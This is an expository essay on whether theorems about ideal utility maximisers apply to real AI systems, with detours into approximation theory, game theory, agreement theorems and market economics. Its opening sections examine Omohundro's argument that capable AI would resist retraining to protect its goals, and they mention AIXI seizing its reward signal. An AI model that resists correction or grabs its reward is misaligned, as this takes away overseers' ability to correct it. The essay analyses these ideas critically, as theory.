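# Ideal agents and physical agents: when results about utility maximisers apply to real systems

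## Agents in mathematics and agents in the world

In decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a mathematical object that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. An agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A physical agent is a physical system or running program, such as an animal, a robot or a chatbot, that acts with limited time, memory and accuracy. Many arguments about the dangers of AI, and some about its safety, prove that ideal agents have some property and then apply the result to physical agents. The property transfers if it also holds for the physical agent, exactly or within a stated error, which is true in some cases but not others.

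The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made one of the best-known arguments of this sort in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is the tendency to protect one's own goals. His example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. If someone tries to change that function so that the robot also plays checkers, the robot still judges the change by its original function. The changed robot would play less chess, so the robot resists, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro claimed that this logic covers any system that is trying to accomplish something,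 including insect hives and committees.

The developers of a neural network that has learned to play chess or answer questions never wrote a utility function into it. They trained it by adjusting a very large set of numerical parameters, a little at a time, towards outputs that scored well. Omohundro thought the chess-robot argument still gave reason to expect such a network to resist retraining. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, he said he did not care whether a system consisted of neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, since the same pressures would act on all of them. To see what that claim depends on, we need to look more closely at the ideal agent.

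### Expected utility and optimal policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains expected utility with an umbrella. Someone is planning a long walk, and the chance of rain is 0.6. There are three possible outcomes: dry but carrying an umbrella (utility 5), wet (utility 0), and dry with free hands (utility 10). The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

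EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Taking the umbrella yields a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the ideal agent takes the umbrella.

The spacing of the utilities matters as well as their order. If the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better act. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which act is better. Errors in the probabilities can also lead an agent to choose a different act. With the original utilities, leaving the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is below one half. A walker who puts the chance at 0.45 when it is really 0.6 will therefore leave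 the umbrella when the ideal agent would take it, but will lose only one unit of expected utility. An agent can thus do nearly as well as the ideal agent even when it acts very differently.

Whether rational agents must maximise expected utility is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to given ends, and sets out four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot readily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

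Unlike the walker with an umbrella, most agents make many choices, and the early ones affect what is possible later. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or in more general models every history, that the agent may meet.

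To compare policies one adds up the rewards they bring. Usually later rewards count for less, by way of a discount factor: a number between 0 and 1, written γ, that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A policy's value is then the expected total of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and an optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds, from any starting state.

The chess robot fits this model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a day of full-time chess gives a reward of 1 and a day split between chess and checkers gives 0.5. An operator comes once to switch the robot from full-time chess to split days, and the robot can either accept or resist, which carries a one-time penalty. With γ = 0.9, full-time chess forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and split days forever are worth 5, so the optimal policy is to resist whenever the penalty is less than 5. With γ = 0.5,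 the robot gives less weight to future rewards and the totals are 2 and 1, so it should resist only when the penalty is less than 1.

The reward in this example counts chess throughout, even on days when the changed robot would value checkers just as much. If each day were instead scored by the goals the robot has on that day, accepting the change would not lower the total, and the robot would have no reason to resist.

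### The form of the argument

Omohundro's reasoning, and a great deal of later reasoning about AI, has three premises:

1. A capable AI system will be close to an ideal maximiser of expected utility.
2. Ideal maximisers provably have some property P.
3. P survives the step from "exactly" to "close to".

The conclusion is that the capable system will have property P. In the chess-robot case, P is protecting its goals. In other cases P is pursuing power, and in the reassuring versions it may be willingness to let a human press the off switch. The argument has the same form and the same burden of proof whether or not its conclusion is welcome.

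Omohundro argued that two kinds of pressure will bring capable systems close to the ideal. The first acts on designers. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) he asked readers to imagine designing the weapon control for Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, and many of the incoming missiles are cheap, inaccurate and likely to land in a field. The controller must repeatedly weigh expected harm against expected cost. With lives at stake, a designer will want it to do so consistently, which he argued means having it maximise an expected utility. The second pressure acts within the system. Competitors and natural selection remove only the irrationalities that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to repair all of them, as far as its resources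 allowed. Omohundro therefore described rational systems as a kind of "attracting surface" for self-improving systems.

Both arguments are about the direction in which systems change, and they don't establish how close a system gets to being an ideal agent, or by when. The argument from self-improvement also assumes a system that already has goals and reasons about how to serve them, which is much of what one would like to establish about a neural network.

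His case for the property itself was informal. He argued that an agent that maximises its utility will keep its utility function, because any other function would lead it to pursue something else. In the 2008 talk he listed three exceptions that apply even to ideal agents: a utility function that refers to its own stored contents, a utility function so large that storing it is a burden, and a conflict in which an agent gains by visibly adopting a desire for revenge, because this makes its threat to retaliate credible. He thought the first two were unlikely in practice. Researchers have since studied the argument in formal models, where its conditions are easier to inspect.

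Omohundro addressed the remaining step, from "exactly" to "close to", by defining "rationally shaped" systems as those that approximate fully rational action as well as their computing resources permit. He reported that such systems, if sufficiently powerful, still show all the troubling drives. Weaker ones might be unable to act on their motivations at first, but would be driven to gain resources until they could. This argument tries to establish the third premise, but only for one kind of closeness to the ideal. A rationally shaped system is the one a perfectly rational designer would choose, given limited computing resources. A machine produced by an imperfect process may perform well and still depart from the ideal in other ways.

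The argument is valid only if "close" means the same thing in the first and third premises. The evidence that a system is close to ideal is nearly always evidence of performance. For example, a chess program that wins almost every game gives up very little expected utility on the positions it meets. But chess games don't test whether the program would block an update to its code. Two programs could win equally often even if one would block the update and the other had no representation of updates at all, so we can't tell from near-perfect play which of the two we have.

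### Three gaps between the ideal and the physical

The most familiar difference is that physical agents compute slowly and know little. Omohundro wrote out the ideal rule for an agent that receives a sensation and takes an action at each of N steps. At every step, the agent considers all the sequences of sensations that might follow, weights the utility of each sequence by its probability, and takes the action with the highest total. With S possible sensations and A possible actions, a direct calculation needs on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations. For ten sensations, ten actions and twenty steps, that is about 2 × 10⁴¹ operations, which would take a computer performing a billion billion operations a second about six million billion years.

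Better algorithms can find an optimal policy for a finite Markov decision process in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But that size tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, so exact solutions are feasible only for problems with a compact description. An agent that must also learn the probabilities from experience works with estimates, and no finite amount of experience in a random environment will in general determine the optimal policy exactly.

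Physical agents are also made of the same stuff as everything around them. In the ideal rule and the standard Markov decision process, the agent stands outside the world and interacts with it only through sensations and actions. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) call this boundary a simplifying assumption, also made by the original version of AIXI, the best-known formal model of an ideal learning agent. They point out that when parts of the environment carry out the agent's computations, other agents can spy on those computations or hack them.

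This gap is awkward for the argument about goal protection, which concerns someone altering the agent. Omohundro's formula uses the same rule and the same utility function to pick every later action, so it does not include an agent whose utility function changes partway through. He noted that there are "subtleties" in defining the model when a system can sense and modify its own structure. The worked example above avoided the difficulty by treating the changed robot as a state of the world whose behaviour was fixed in advance. This is legitimate, but it assumes that the robot can predict what it would do after the change and that outcomes are judged by its present utility function.

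The remaining difference is in the agent's origin. An ideal agent has a utility function by definition, while a trained network has whatever its training produced. The reward in a Markov decision process can be used to train a policy, but a policy that earns a high reward need not represent the reward or predict the future. It may be closer to a large table of good responses. It may also contain something that functions as a goal but differs from the reward, which can happen if the two agreed in every situation that came up in training.

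Omohundro came close to this point in his talk when he said that designers may at first encode goals implicitly, "buried" in a complicated algorithm. He expected the system to make those goals explicit. If it could model the effects of its actions to some extent, it would foresee that later versions of itself would make further changes, and it would want its present goals stated clearly enough to bind those versions. This is a reasonable reply about badly documented goals, but it assumes that the system already has a goal and acts on it, which is an open question for a trained network.

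More computing power narrows the first of these gaps, but the agent is still part of the world it acts on. Whether more computing power makes trained networks more like maximisers is an empirical question.

### Why study ideal agents first

The best reason to begin with the ideal, despite these difficulties, comes from the history of chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that a person was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because chess moves, unlike steps in arithmetic, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon, in the first paper on computer chess, described how to play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations to the end. The tree is finite, because a game is drawn after a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move, but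 no computer could search all of it. Shannon went on to describe more modest methods, such as counting the balance of pieces and searching only part of the tree. It took another 47 years, and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning (a way of skipping branches that cannot affect the choice), before Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, calls this way of working "unbounded analysis", which means asking what a program would do if it had more computing power than physics allows. Someone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power certainly cannot solve it with a real computer, and is probably confused about what the problem is, as Poe was. A full specification also settles disputes. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could defend it by saying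 they had meant something else. Yudkowsky also argues that greater ability may remove a program's quirks, which bears directly on the first premise. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while the strongest modern ones look to a human as if they are simply making good moves.

He describes several pitfalls of this approach. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would expose can survive for years. Theorists can also easily simplify away the thing that was confusing. An agent that could simulate its successor exactly would have no trouble judging whether to build it, but it would have to be larger than the successor, so this solution is useless to an agent that wants to build something at least as capable as itself. Theorists can just as easily hide the hard part behind a symbol, for example by adding a term for "the expected utility of everything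 the agent's actions do to the agent itself" without ever saying how to compute it. He also warns against conflating unlimited computing power with other unrealistic assumptions, such as an environment that stays still while the agent computes, or an agent that knows its surroundings perfectly.

Chess is an easier case than most. The program sits outside the board, where no move can damage it, and the rules define winning. Limited computation was the only one of the three gaps that applied, and dealing with it still took 47 years. Shannon's perfect player made the task clear, but it did not describe even Deep Blue. A perfect player never loses a position that it could have drawn, and Deep Blue had no such guarantee.

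Muehlhauser and Hibbard make a similar case under the name of exploratory engineering, the study of devices that physical law permits but nobody can yet build. Turing worked out the powers and limits of mechanical computers before anyone had constructed one, and theorists worked out the mechanics of spaceflight before Sputnik. Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that theoretical models of AI may never lead to useful designs in the same way. They do not dwell on a further difference, which is that the theorist's equations of mechanics hold for any rocket, but no comparable law makes a trained network act according to the formula for expected utility. Their comparison with Butler Lampson's work on computer security is more modest and better. His theoretical models identified the "confinement problem" in 1973, which gave engineers something definite to look for. Engineers can likewise use an ideal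 agent to identify hazards to check for, even if nobody can show that a given machine resembles it.

Much of the disagreement about such models comes from two different purposes, which John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agency, distinguishes in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* A theorist who wants to design an agent needs to prove that at least one workable design has the desired properties. The stronger those properties are the better, even if most existing agents lack them. Someone who wants to describe existing agents needs a result that holds for every system of a certain kind, and will accept weaker properties if real systems have them. Wentworth's example is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements that eventually arrives at sensible beliefs despite finite resources. It was a major advance in designing agents but helps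 little in describing existing ones, since bacteria and cats (and, more debatably, humans) probably have no logical inductors inside them. He holds that AI safety needs both kinds of theory, and says that his own interest is in describing existing systems, including organisms, markets and neural networks.

Omohundro concludes that almost all sufficiently powerful systems will protect their goals. This is a claim about how systems will behave, but his main support for it, expected utility theory, is a standard for how an agent ought to choose. If an engineer builds a chess robot around an explicit utility function and a strong planner that can foresee changes to its own code, the robot will choose largely as the theory prescribes, and the argument mostly applies. To apply it to a trained network, someone would first have to show that training produces agents of that kind, and that cannot be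 derived from expected utility theory.

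## When a result about an ideal object holds for an approximation

Arguments from an exact ideal to something close to it are common outside the theory of agents. Physicists calculate the behaviour of a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules, and economists calculate prices as if traders never made mistakes. Some of the conclusions hold for real gases and traders and others fail, and one can often prove which.

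### Approximation and idealisation

In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2012) distinguishes approximations from idealisations, which scientists often treat as the same thing. An approximation is an inexact description of the system of interest. An idealisation is a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the system of interest.

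One of his examples is a body that falls from rest through a thin medium such as air. Its speed after t seconds is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures friction. Early in the fall, the simpler formula v = gt is nearly right. With k = 0.01 it is 1 per cent too high after two seconds, though 58 per cent too high after a hundred. As a statement about the real body, v = gt is an approximation. One can also imagine a second body falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly true. That imaginary body is an idealisation of the real one.

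Whether an idealisation works depends on the property being studied. For example, we can use a clay brick to predict how a wooden block stacks, but not how it floats.

We can drop the imaginary system and keep the inexact description. Norton's main point is that we sometimes cannot do the reverse and find an imaginary system that fits the description exactly. A growing colony of bacteria roughly follows an exponential law. The law ignores that bacteria come in whole numbers, but the proportional error shrinks as the colony grows. Yet an infinite colony would not obey the law perfectly, because the law would then reduce to "infinity equals infinity", which does not describe growth.

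His geometrical examples illustrate the problem. One starts with a capsule, made by inserting a cylinder of length a between the two halves of a sphere of radius 1. Its surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. The ratio of surface to volume is 2.12 when a is 10 and 2.01 when a is 100, and it tends to 2 as the capsule grows. An infinite cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a sound idealisation of a long capsule.

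Now take the same sphere and stretch it evenly in one direction, so that it becomes an ellipsoid of half-length a. As a goes to infinity, this shape also turns into an infinite cylinder of radius 1. But the ellipsoid's volume is 4πa/3 and its surface area approaches π²a, so the ratio tends to

π²a ÷ (4πa/3) = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36

The difference comes from the taper. A capsule's end caps have a fixed size, so they make up a smaller share of a longer capsule. An ellipsoid of any length narrows along its whole length, and the narrow parts have more surface for their volume. Using the infinite cylinder to predict the ratio would therefore give a value about 15 per cent too low for every very long ellipsoid, and further stretching would not reduce the error.

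Sometimes there is no limiting object. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius, so it tends to zero as the sphere grows. Zero is therefore a good approximation for very large spheres, but there is no infinite sphere with that ratio, because its surface would consist of points infinitely far from its centre and there are no such points.

Norton finds the same problems in statistical physics, where letting the number of components go to infinity is standard practice. A finite chain of masses joined by springs conserves energy, and its present state fixes its future. An infinite chain can start moving spontaneously, which violates both principles. Physicists can still calculate a quantity for n components, let n grow, and use the limit to describe a large real system very accurately. They go wrong only if they assume that a system with infinitely many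 components would have that same value.

As a sequence of objects approaches a limit object, their properties may approach values that the limit object doesn't have. To find out what very long ellipsoids are like, one therefore has to do the calculation for those ellipsoids rather than for the limit object.

### Properties and distances

Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a mathematical deduction is useful in physics only if its conclusion stays approximately true when its premise is only approximately true. His reason was that measurements are never exact. A thermometer accurate to 0.2 degrees cannot distinguish 10°C from 9.99°C or 10.01°C, so a physicist who starts from "exactly 10°C" has picked one of infinitely many numbers that fit the reading equally well. Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, turns Duhem's requirement into a rule about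 inference. The fact that a model has some property justifies concluding that the real phenomenon has it only if all sufficiently similar models have it too. An inference that meets this necessary condition can still be bad for other reasons.

Duhem took his example of a useless deduction from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who had studied a particle sliding without friction on a surface shaped like a bull's head, with horns and ears stretching to infinity. Arbitrarily small changes in the starting position and velocity can decide whether the particle stays in a bounded region forever or eventually slides away to infinity, so physicists could not predict which would happen, however much their measurements improved.

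Yet the problem is well behaved by Hadamard's own later standard, since starting points that are close enough together lead to paths that are close together. Fletcher explains the puzzle by pointing out that Hadamard counted two paths as similar if they stayed close over some finite period, while Duhem asked whether they stayed close for all future time. The choice matters even for two bodies that move in the same direction with the same acceleration. If their speeds differ by a millimetre per second, they are 6 centimetres further apart after a minute and more than 31 kilometres further apart after a year. A small enough difference in speed keeps them close for any given finite period, but over unlimited time any difference moves them arbitrarily far apart.

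To ask whether a result transfers, then, one has to name a property and a distance. Let S be the ideal system, d(R, S) the distance of a real system R from it, and F a number that measures the property, such as a price or a ratio. The property transfers if, for every error η that one is willing to accept, there is some δ greater than zero such that

|F(R) − F(S)| ≤ η whenever d(R, S) ≤ δ

For a yes-or-no property, the requirement is that every system within some distance δ of the ideal has it.

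The ellipsoid passes this test for one property and fails it for another. If the ellipsoid is long enough, any fixed stretch around its middle is as close as one likes to a cylinder. If closeness means resemblance over such a stretch, the cylinder's surface-to-volume ratio holds approximately for the stretch but not for the whole ellipsoid.

Some results hold at any distance from the ideal because they don't depend on the assumption that is false. Others weaken at a known rate, so anyone who can measure the distance can calculate the error. Others are fragile, meaning that they can fail badly however small the distance is. A result is robust if it still holds, or weakens only slightly, when its assumptions are slightly false. How quickly a result weakens also matters in practice, because a proof that it approximately holds within some distance δ of the ideal is little help if no real system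 can get that close.

### A small tolerance in a long game

A well-known example of fragility in game theory comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player more points whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

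Suppose the same two players play exactly 100 rounds and know this in advance. Both defect in the last round, because their choices there can't affect any later round. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, both defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, both players defect in all 100 rounds, and each averages 1 point a round.

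An epsilon-equilibrium relaxes the definition slightly: no player can gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing strategy alone. Consider the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and defecting ever after. If both players use it, they cooperate throughout and each scores 300. A player who instead defects for the first time in round k scores 3 for each of the k − 1 rounds before, 5 in round k, and 1 in each round that remains:

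3(k − 1) + 5 + (100 − k) = 2k + 102

The best choice is to defect only in round 100, for a total of 302, which is a gain of 2 points, or 0.02 a round. If both players ignore average gains of 0.02, full cooperation is stable and each averages 3 points instead of 1.

A player who passes up those 2 points scores less than 1 per cent below the best possible against this opponent, yet both players do the opposite of the exact prediction in every round. The tolerance does not guarantee cooperation, because permanent defection is still an equilibrium. It replaces the exact prediction with a wide range of possible outcomes.

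For a game of any given length, the theorem still holds if the tolerance is small enough, but no positive tolerance is small enough for every length. In a game of T rounds, the gain from defecting at the end averages 2/T a round, so any positive tolerance allows full cooperation if the game is long enough. A tolerance of 0.001, for example, allows it from 2,000 rounds. But if the game lasts 100 rounds and the players do not randomise, both must defect in every round when the tolerance is below 0.01. If either player ever cooperated, a player who cooperated in the last round with any cooperation could do better by defecting from then on. That player would gain at least 1 point in that round, or 0.01 a round averaged over the game, and lose nothing later.

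The way players average their gains also matters. If a player averages only over the rounds that remain, a gain of 2 points in the last round is far above a tolerance of 0.02. Players who recalculate this way at every round can keep cooperating only while at least 100 rounds remain. They can therefore cooperate in only the first round of a 100-round game, but in the first 901 rounds of a 1,000-round game.

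The economist Roy Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, studied the idea in a Cournot market repeated a finite number of times. In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the total determines the price. As in the dilemma, each firm would do better if all produced less, but each is tempted to produce more. Radner assumed that firms are satisfied with getting close to their best response to one another's strategies, and found that they could sustain collusion in a long-lived industry. Tolerated losses can have similarly disproportionate effects on epsilon-optimal agents that can modify themselves.

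### Agreement between people who reason almost ideally

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved the agreement theorem in 1976. It concerns two people, Alice and Bob, who start with the same prior, meaning they assign the same probability to every possible state of the world. They then learn different things and update their probabilities correctly. If their resulting estimates of the chance of some event are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

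In the proof, common knowledge of the estimates implies that there is a public event M, which both people recognise whenever it happens. Throughout M, Alice's estimate is the same number p, whatever else she has learned. Her average estimate over all the ways M can happen is therefore p, and this average is also her prior probability of the disputed event given M. By the same reasoning, Bob's estimate q is his prior probability of the disputed event given M. They share a prior, so p and q are equal.

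Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree if that knowledge falls slightly short of common knowledge. Suppose somebody places a card numbered from 1 to 4 face down, with each number equally likely. Alice learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is a 4. They want the probability that it is a 2 or a 3. If the card is a 1, Alice's answer is 1/2 and Bob's is 2/3, and each can work out the other's answer in advance. But Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his answer. As far as he can tell, the card could be a 3, in which case Alice would be unable to rule out a 4 and would not know his answer.

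Alice and Bob can resolve this by telling each other their estimates. Alice announces 1/2, which tells Bob nothing new. Bob announces 2/3, which publicly rules out the 4. If the card were a 3, Alice would now be certain of it, so when she repeats 1/2, Bob can rule out the 3 as well, and he moves to 1/2. They now agree, but their shared estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. If the card had been a 2, the conversation would have been the same, and Bob's estimate would have moved away from the truth.

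Real people never complete an infinite hierarchy of knowledge, so the theorem is useful only if a version of it holds under a weaker condition. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed such a condition, common p-belief, in 1989. A fact is common p-belief if some event has occurred such that, whenever it occurs, everyone assigns a probability of at least p both to that event and to the fact. Monderer and Samet proved that if two people's estimates are common p-belief, the estimates differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the bound to 1 − p. In his argument, each person assigns a probability of at least p to both of them being in the situation where they hold these beliefs. If the disputed event has probability x in that situation, each estimate must lie between px and px + (1 − p), an interval of width 1 − p.

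He also showed that the bound is the best possible. When p is 0.9, his example is an urn with one red ball, nine white balls and one blue ball, from which somebody draws one. Alice can tell only whether the ball is blue, and Bob only whether it is red. If it is white, Alice is certain that it is not blue, while Bob gives that a probability of 0.9, so their estimates differ by exactly 0.1. Each is 90 per cent sure that the ball is white, and therefore that these are the two estimates.

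The agreement theorem is thus robust, with a known rate, when common p-belief measures the distance from common knowledge. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove similar bounds for general probability spaces, including those with a continuum of states. They use one number to measure how nearly each person's information picks out the event on which the common knowledge rests, and another to measure how nearly that event guarantees the fact in question. Their bound on the gap between the two people's estimates depends only on these numbers and on how precisely each person knows the other's estimate. The paper also covers people who exchange information over a noisy channel.

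Aumann's ideal reasoners also have unlimited time to talk and to calculate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began his work on the theorem by conjecturing that this was why it fails to describe real disputes. The conversation might take absurdly long, since in the worst case exact agreement requires the two to exchange everything they know. He found instead that approximate agreement is cheap. If Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates, then after at most

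1/(δε²)

messages they will agree to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To agree within a quarter with a probability of at least three quarters, they need at most 64 messages. The number does not depend on how much either of them knows.

The proof tracks the average of the square of an estimate over all possible states of the world. This average rises as a person learns more, because better-informed estimates spread out towards 0 and 1. As long as the two people disagree by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, because no estimate can, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

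The limits on computation were harder to deal with. A person who estimates probabilities by sampling will usually get close to the ideal number. But if people round their announcements and the ideal number lies on the border between two possible messages, even a tiny error can change the message. Aaronson removed this problem, which he calls a knife-edge, by having both parties add a little random noise to what they announce, so that small estimation errors have only small effects. Reasoners with limited computing power can then imitate the ideal conversation so well that an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the difference.

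The computation the imitation requires does not grow with how much the two people know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When the tolerances δ and ε are both 1/4, that expression equals 262,144, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure is not practical. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as open questions under what conditions people can reach agreement by efficient computation and under what conditions the estimate they agree on is roughly correct.

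These results make the persistence of actual disagreement more puzzling, and Aaronson explains it by arguing that the common prior is the wrong idealisation. A religious upbringing, for example, partly forms children's priors; the children are not updating a shared prior over all possible religions. He also points out how much real arguments differ from the model. If Bob puts the chance of some technology arriving by 2050 at 5 per cent and Alice replies that she puts it at 90 per cent, then in the model she should expect her reply to move his estimate, on average, to 90 per cent.

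How much a slight difference in priors weakens Aumann's theorem depends again on whether the priors are compared by subtraction or by division. Suppose that, by subtraction, Alice's and Bob's priors differ by at most one in a million on any event. There may still be a piece of news with a prior probability of one in a million after which Alice is certain that a claim is true and Bob is certain that it is false. Once the news is public, their total disagreement is common knowledge. Now suppose instead that the probabilities they give to each state differ by at most 1 per cent of their size. Aumann's proof, adapted to two priors, then shows that estimates which are common knowledge differ by at most about 2 per cent of their size.

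### Traders who bid at random

A result about an ideal system sometimes holds for a system that is far from ideal, because the result depends little on the assumption that the system violates. Economists usually derive the efficiency of competitive markets from the assumption that traders maximise their own gains. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much the result depends on this assumption by replacing the human traders in a market experiment with programs that made random bids and offers.

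The market was a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce offers, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. The programs did not learn, remember or try to make a profit. In one version, Gode and Sunder imposed a budget constraint, so that a buyer's random bid could not exceed the good's value to that buyer and a seller's random offer could not fall below the seller's cost. Another version had no such constraint.

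They measured allocative efficiency, which is the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers can supply it at costs of 2, 5 and 9. The total gain is largest when the buyers at 10 and 8 trade with the sellers at 2 and 5, which yields 18 − 7 = 11. If the buyer at 4 first buys from the seller at 2, and the buyer at 10 then buys from the seller at 5, the total gain is 7, an efficiency of 64 per cent.

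With the budget constraint, the random traders reached close to 100 per cent efficiency. LiCalzi and colleagues describe this as similar to human subjects' results in laboratory experiments. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

A rough explanation is that the people with the most to gain from trading are the most likely to trade, even though nobody is trying to bring this about. If each buyer bids at random between 0 and the value they place on the good, a buyer who values it at 10 will bid enough to meet an offer of 6 four times in ten, while a buyer who values it at 4 never will.

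However, the ban on losing trades restores a little of the rationality that the experiment was meant to remove, since the rules of an ordinary market don't stop people from paying more than a thing is worth to them. The result suggests that efficiency in this kind of market needs very little rationality from the traders, rather than none.

The result also concerns only efficiency. Whether prices in such simulations settle near their theoretical equilibrium is a separate and disputed question. *Importance of Being Intelligent* (Sunder, 2022), a retrospective on this work, reports that in simulations with simple artificial traders, some important market outcomes are robust to the traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it. Because random traders can also make a market efficient, a market's efficiency, like a chess program's wins, is poor evidence that the participants resemble ideal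 agents.

### Meeting more of the ideal conditions

A system that satisfies nine of ten ideal conditions is not necessarily closer to the ideal result than one that satisfies eight. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this for economies in 1956. In the standard theory, an economy that meets a list of conditions reaches a Pareto optimum, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. One condition is that each price equals the cost of producing one more unit. As the Encyclopedia.com entry *Theory of Second Best* explains, a firm with monopoly power breaks this condition by charging more. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that once something prevents one condition from holding, satisfying the others is in general no longer best, even where it remains possible.

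An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Buyers will pay 100 − q for the q-th unit of a product. Each unit costs 20 to make and does 40 worth of damage to the factory's neighbours. A unit is worth making only if somebody will pay more than 60 for it, so the best output is 40. Producing q units gives buyers, producers and neighbours a combined net benefit of 40q − q²/2.

The ideal has two conditions: the producers compete, and a tax makes them pay for the damage. Competing producers expand until the price falls to their own cost, while a monopolist picks the output that maximises its profit. The four combinations are as follows.

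| Market | Output | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, tax of 40 | 40 | 800 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | 0 |
| Monopoly, tax of 40 | 20 | 600 |
| Monopoly, no tax | 40 | 800 |

The market that breaks both conditions produces the same total benefit, 800, as the market that meets both. The monopolist restricts output to keep the price up, and this happens to cancel the overproduction caused by ignoring the damage. Breaking up the monopoly alone would reduce the total benefit to zero, and a tax alone would reduce it to 600.

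The exact cancellation depends on the chosen numbers, but the lesson is general. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* states the theorem that when an economy breaks two or more of the conditions, repairing one is not guaranteed to be an improvement, and breaking another may even help. The work criticises the theory, likening it to filling imaginary boxes. The theorem does give little guidance by itself. It does not imply that partial repairs usually do harm or that things should be left as they are. Judging the effect of a repair requires working out how the remaining faults interact.

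The theorem does not rule out that the ideal result is robust. It shows that the number of conditions a system meets is a bad measure of its distance from the ideal, but the size of each departure may be a good one. If each unit did damage of only 4 instead of 40, competition without a tax would achieve 2,880 of a possible 2,888. In this market, small departures do little harm, whether or not they offset one another. When departures are large, correcting one can remove what was offsetting another.

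## What it means for a physical system to have a utility function

Measuring how far a physical system is from an ideal maximiser requires specifying what the system is supposed to maximise. Someone who says a machine has a utility function might mean that some utility function describes its behaviour, that a utility function is the best way to predict its behaviour, or that some part of the machine works as a utility function. All three are true of a chess program that searches for the moves that score highest under a written scoring rule. Only the first and weakest claim is true of a falling stone, because some utility function describes the behaviour of any system.

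### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The proof takes a few lines. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, starts from any policy at all. For every history h and every action a, he defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and one that departs from it collects less, so the policy maximises the total exactly.

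One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose that at each step it could either twitch or keep still, and that twitching has a utility of 1 and keeping still 0, whatever has happened before. Over ten steps the robot scores 10, while a robot that kept still once would score 9. The twitching robot therefore maximises this utility function exactly.

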